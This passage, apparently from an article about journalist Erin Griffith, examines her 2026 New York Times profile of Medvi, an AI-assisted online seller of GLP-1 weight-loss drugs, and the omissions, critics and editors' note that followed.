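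The idea spread quickly. Four months after Griffith's article, Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s ‘Tiny Team’ Era Is Here* (2025) reported that founders were competing for the lowest headcount. By April 2026, a website was calling itself the "tiny teams hall of fame", according to The Star's *Smaller is better in Silicon Valley’s ‘tiny team’ moment* (2026). That month Griffith returned to the theme in her profile of Medvi, *How A.I. Helped One Man (and His Brother)* (2026). Founders who boast of a small staff have a reason to leave contractors and outside suppliers out of the count. Griffith's essays on faking it describe the same temptation with user numbers.

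### Her own views on AI

Griffith's opinions in these articles are mostly about investors. In 2024 she called the hype around AI "deafening", a judgement on the people talking about the technology that leaves open whether they are right. Her most direct statement about AI itself is still the one in her 2017 column, which she qualified with "could". Her Fortune column on the jobs that private equity and venture capital destroy was about technology in general, not AI.

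In the driverless-car feature, the 2017 column and the funding article, Griffith does not say whether she thinks advanced AI is dangerous or how governments should control it. The feature covers hacking, privacy, ethics and lost jobs in a single sentence, then reports the industry's belief that all of these would be "worked out". The funding article gives xAI's valuation but does not discuss what the company's models can do or how safe they are. These questions are largely outside her beat, and other reporters at the paper cover them.

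## The 2026 profile of Medvi and the Times's correction

On 2 April 2026 the Times published Griffith's *How A.I. Helped One Man (and His Brother)*, a profile of Matthew Gallagher and his company, Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. These are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a hormone that reduces appetite and include Ozempic and Wegovy. About a week later the Times added an editors' note because the article had left out a government warning to Medvi and a lawsuit against the company. Jonathan Low's blog post *A $1.8 Billion Business Built With AI and A Payroll of Two* (2026) preserves the original wording.

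Gallagher, 41, had previously run Watch Gang, a wristwatch start-up that employed 60 people and never made a profit. By Griffith's account, he took two months to launch Medvi from his house in Los Angeles, using $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. He built the website with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, made advertisements with image and video generators, and used a chatbot to answer customers. Medvi opened in September 2024 and gained 300 customers in its first month. By the end of 2025 it had 250,000 customers, and it made a net profit of $65 million that year on sales of $401 million.

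Griffith also reported Medvi's problems. The chatbot sometimes made up prices, which Gallagher honoured, and it told people that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it didn't. It passed anyone who wanted a human to Gallagher's phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls. In March 2025 he made a small change to the website and went for a hike, not knowing that he had broken it. Nobody else could fix it, and he lost about 200 potential customers while he ran home. He then hired two engineers on contract and, that April, his brother Elliot. The opening of the article puts Elliot's arrival after the $401 million in sales, so a quick reader could think that Gallagher had made all of those sales alone.

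### Who did the work

Medvi finds the customers, and other companies do most of the remaining work. Software from CareValidate and OpenLoop Health connects each customer with a doctor, who decides whether to prescribe, and a pharmacy, which fills and ships the order. Both firms later began answering customer service calls too. Gallagher hired a law firm, an accounting firm and agencies that bought advertising. Seven contract account managers each looked after several hundred customers. Griffith reported all of this, but her article's headline and opening included only the brothers in the head count.

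Medvi's profit was 16.2% of its sales, so it spent about $336 million in 2025. Griffith wrote that the money went to the telehealth platforms' fees, then to marketing and then to software, so most of it went to other companies, which have their own employees. She compared Medvi with Hims & Hers Health, an older rival with 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in sales, or just under $1 million per employee. At that rate, a company with Medvi's sales would need about 400 people. Some of the difference between that number and Medvi's actual headcount may be efficiency, but some of it is people on other companies' payrolls, and the article doesn't include enough information to separate the two.

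### The $1.8 billion and Altman's prediction

The $1.8 billion in the headline was what Medvi was "on track" to sell in 2026, not its valuation or its sales to date. Griffith asked whether a "$1.8 billion company" could have just two employees, a phrase that in business journalism normally refers to what a company is worth. She acknowledged further down that Medvi had no official valuation because it had never raised outside money. The Decoder, a technology news site, made a different mistake in *Telehealth startup Medvi generated billions in revenue with AI-powered fake advertising*, reporting that Medvi had already reached $1.8 billion in revenue.

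Gallagher said Medvi was taking in more than $3 million a day. Sales of $3 million a day would come to $1.1 billion a year. Reaching the projected $1.8 billion would take an average of $4.9 million a day, so the projection probably assumed that Medvi would keep growing quickly. The company had started selling erectile dysfunction drugs and other men's health products in February, and Gallagher expected that business to overtake weight-loss drugs within four months.

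Griffith presented Medvi as a near match for a prediction by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said on a podcast in 2024 that AI would make possible a one-person business worth $1 billion. Altman told Griffith by email that he appeared to have won a bet with other technology executives about when it would happen, and that he "would like to meet the guy". Medvi did not strictly fit the description, because it had two employees and several contractors, and no one had valued it. A buyer might well have paid $1 billion, which was only about 15 times its 2025 profit, but would first have wanted to know how long the profit could last.

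### What the article left out

Six weeks before the profile appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Medvi a warning letter about compounded drugs, which a pharmacy mixes itself and the FDA does not approve. According to *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026), an article in the trade publication Drug Discovery & Development, the FDA objected to claims on the website medvi.io in the letter, dated 20 February 2026. The agency said the site falsely suggested that Medvi made the drugs, and that phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" falsely implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. If Medvi did not correct the violations, the government could seize products or seek an injunction.

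Such a letter is a regulator's accusation, not a court's finding. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among about 30 companies that received warnings. In a letter to another seller on the same date, the FDA said it had reviewed that company's site in December 2025 and cited the parts of federal drug law that deal with false or misleading claims (*Join Josie*, 2026).

Gallagher disputed that the warning was meant for his company. He said Medvi's own site was medvi.org, and medvi.io was run by an affiliate, a marketer paid to send customers to a seller. According to Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees*, he said the affiliate had used the company's name without permission. In a statement on 8 April, Medvi said it had "never received a letter from the FDA". But Buntz reported that the agency had addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi", at a Delaware address, and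 used one of Medvi's email addresses.

Harrison Dupré's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, published by the technology news site Futurism, provides further evidence against Gallagher's account. When she first examined medvi.io in 2025, it had no notice that an affiliate ran it, and it directed questions to an address at medvi.org. In December 2025, medvi.org also displayed pictures of drug containers with Medvi's name on them, the kind of image the FDA objected to on medvi.io. Medvi did not answer when she asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over medvi.io. The letter to Medvi concerned claims on medvi.io, but who controlled that site in December 2025 remains disputed.

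Griffith also left out *James v. Medvi LLC*, a class action filed in a federal court in California on 20 March, 13 days before the article. The plaintiff, suing on behalf of everyone in the same position, alleges that Medvi benefited from affiliates' spam, including an email with the subject line "This might be the easiest way to start ..." that led to a page on Medvi's site. According to Buntz, the plaintiff seeks $1,000 for each unlawful email, and the class includes 100,000 people or more by the plaintiff's estimate. At one email per person, that would come to at least $100 million, well above Medvi's profit for 2025.

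Another class action, from November 2025, names OpenLoop and a pharmacy as defendants, but not Medvi. It concerns tablets of tirzepatide, a GLP-1 drug approved as an injection. The plaintiff reports buying the tablets through Medvi and alleges that digestion destroys the drug before it can work.

The profile omitted only some of the earlier press coverage. In May 2025, Maggie Harrison Dupré, in *This Sleazy GLP-1 Prescription Site Is Using Deepfaked "Before-and-After" Photos*, had traced Medvi's photographs of patients to their sources. The pictures of "Michael P", who had supposedly lost 48 pounds with Medvi, came from a man who had posted them on Reddit years earlier, after he stopped drinking. Somebody had changed his face, apparently with AI. Tzvi Doron, a doctor pictured on the site, told her he had nothing to do with the company.

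Griffith did write that the first website had used weight-loss photographs from around the web "with the faces changed". She also mentioned a row of media logos, including the Times's, which made it look as if news organisations had covered Medvi when it had only advertised with them. But she did not mention Doron, and she called the photographs one of several "shortcuts" that Gallagher later fixed by using pictures of real customers.

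That last claim appears to be wrong, or at least out of date. *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy AI Startup*, by Harrison Dupré, describes an archived copy of medvi.org from March 2026. The names Michael P, Sandra K and Melissa C were still there, but with pictures of different people. Sandra's fingers merged into her phone, a typical fault of AI-generated images. Another telehealth company, NextMed, settled federal charges that it had, among other things, used fake before-and-after photographs, according to *Health Care Marketing Enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

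### The critics and Medvi's defence

Harrison Dupré objected most that readers had to get through thirty paragraphs, most of them admiring, before they learned about the altered photographs. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and hospital executive, told her that the Times should have covered Medvi as a health story. This is probably the most useful criticism, because it explains how an experienced reporter could miss a warning from the FDA. A start-up reporter asks about growth, funding and staff, while a health reporter would start by asking who makes the drug and whether it is approved.

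Techdirt, a technology policy blog, went much further in *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* and called for a retraction. It accused the Times of starting from the idea that Altman was right and then finding a company to prove it. That is a guess, and Techdirt offers no evidence for it beyond the Times article itself. Techdirt also argued that Medvi's success had very little to do with AI, yet it blamed AI for making deceptive advertising so cheap that a man with $20,000 could produce it at home. If AI did that, it had a great deal to do with Medvi's success.

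In *The back story behind the first “$1.8 Billion” dollar “AI Company”*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the profile was not the Times's "finest hour" and that Medvi was a warning of how people can abuse AI. He also quoted an unnamed friend who doubted the revenue figure, asking why that would be the only thing Medvi was honest about.

Some of the worst evidence against Medvi came out only after the profile. On 3 April, Buntz searched Meta's advertising library and found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi. Many ran under the names of doctors who appeared to be invented, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Business Insider investigated the same practice in Newsham (2026), *Medvi, the AI-powered telehealth company, is fueled by ads*. The library was already open to anyone before 2 April, so Griffith could have found such advertisements.

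Gallagher again blamed affiliates, which he said accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising. He said that company policy required advertisers to disclose actors or AI playing doctors, or not to use them, and that Medvi worked to get offending advertisements removed. This is plausible for the affiliates' advertisements, since a company cannot watch every marketer it pays. But by his estimate about 70% of the advertising did not come from affiliates, and Medvi earned money from the customers the affiliates sent. Medvi's statement that it had only "recently become aware" of the doctors is harder to believe, because its own website had a disclaimer that people in advertisements might be "actors or AI portraying doctors".

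Gallagher also defended the business in a post on X, arguing that companies like his had pushed drug makers to lower their prices and made treatment available to people at home. He offered no figures, but cheaper access is a real benefit if the drugs work and a doctor has properly considered each patient.

### What the accounts could confirm

The best point in Griffith's favour is that the Times saw Medvi's financial records to verify its revenue and profits, and interviewed Gallagher's business partners. The figures are at least consistent with each other. Sales of $401 million from 250,000 customers come to about $1,600 each, or nine months at the lowest introductory price of $179. This does not prove the revenue, but Marcus's friend doubts it because of Medvi's general dishonesty, not because of any fault in the accounts.

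Accounts like these show that customers paid, but not whether they came because of a truthful advertisement, a search engine or a doctor who did not exist. To find that out, Griffith would have needed to see sales broken down by advertising source, refunds, complaints and the advertisements themselves. The gap is strange because she had written about founders faking popularity since 2016.

Apart from the brothers, Griffith quoted four people in the profile. Two ran the firms that Medvi paid for its doctors and pharmacies, and a third was a venture capitalist who had advised Gallagher. The fourth was Altman, whose company makes one of the tools in the story and whose prediction the story supported. None of them had much reason to bring up the FDA, but a customer, a rival or a doctor with no stake in the company might have mentioned it.

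It is even harder to tell from the accounts how much of the growth came from AI. Medvi also had very good timing, because it opened during a shortage of the two main GLP-1 drugs, when Americans wanted cheaper versions. Federal law generally forbids pharmacies to copy approved drugs, but allows it in some circumstances, including during a shortage. The FDA declared the shortages over in December 2024 and February 2025, and many sellers moved to "personalised" versions with added ingredients such as vitamin B12. On 1 April 2026, the day before the profile, the agency said such mixtures might still count as copies. Buntz concluded that Medvi's business depends on a shrinking legal gap. If so, Medvi's sales owe a good deal to drug law, and the projection of $1.8 billion depended on regulators as well as AI.

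A fairer test of how much AI helped Medvi would compare it with similar sellers. According to the complaint against OpenLoop, Medvi was one of dozens of online shops that used the same company for medical services. They could all buy the same AI tools. If most of them stayed small, Gallagher must have had some other advantage, such as skill in using the tools, better marketing or fewer scruples about advertising. Griffith compared Medvi mainly with Hims, a much larger company that started years earlier, and with Gallagher's own watch business, which sold a different product.

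### The editors' note and later developments

The Times had added its note by 10 April, when a lawyer posted it on X. The editors wrote that many readers had pointed out the legal and regulatory actions against Medvi, and that the article "should have included that information". They added the FDA letter and the California lawsuit to the text, as Harrison Dupré reported in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article That Glazed a Sleazy AI Startup*. In the passage she quoted, the editors did not withdraw the sales figures or the idea that AI had built the company, or mention the photographs that had supposedly come from real customers. None of the critics quotes a response from Griffith.

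On 11 April the Malaysian newspaper The Star printed a shortened version of the profile under licence, *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026). This version left out the additions: the note, the FDA letter and the lawsuit. It kept the admission that Medvi had altered photographs but dropped the sentence about "shortcuts".

The lawsuit was still pending when the Times amended the article. In June the FDA sent 25 more warning letters to telehealth companies over their claims about compounded GLP-1 drugs, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). Some of those companies had told customers that their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy".
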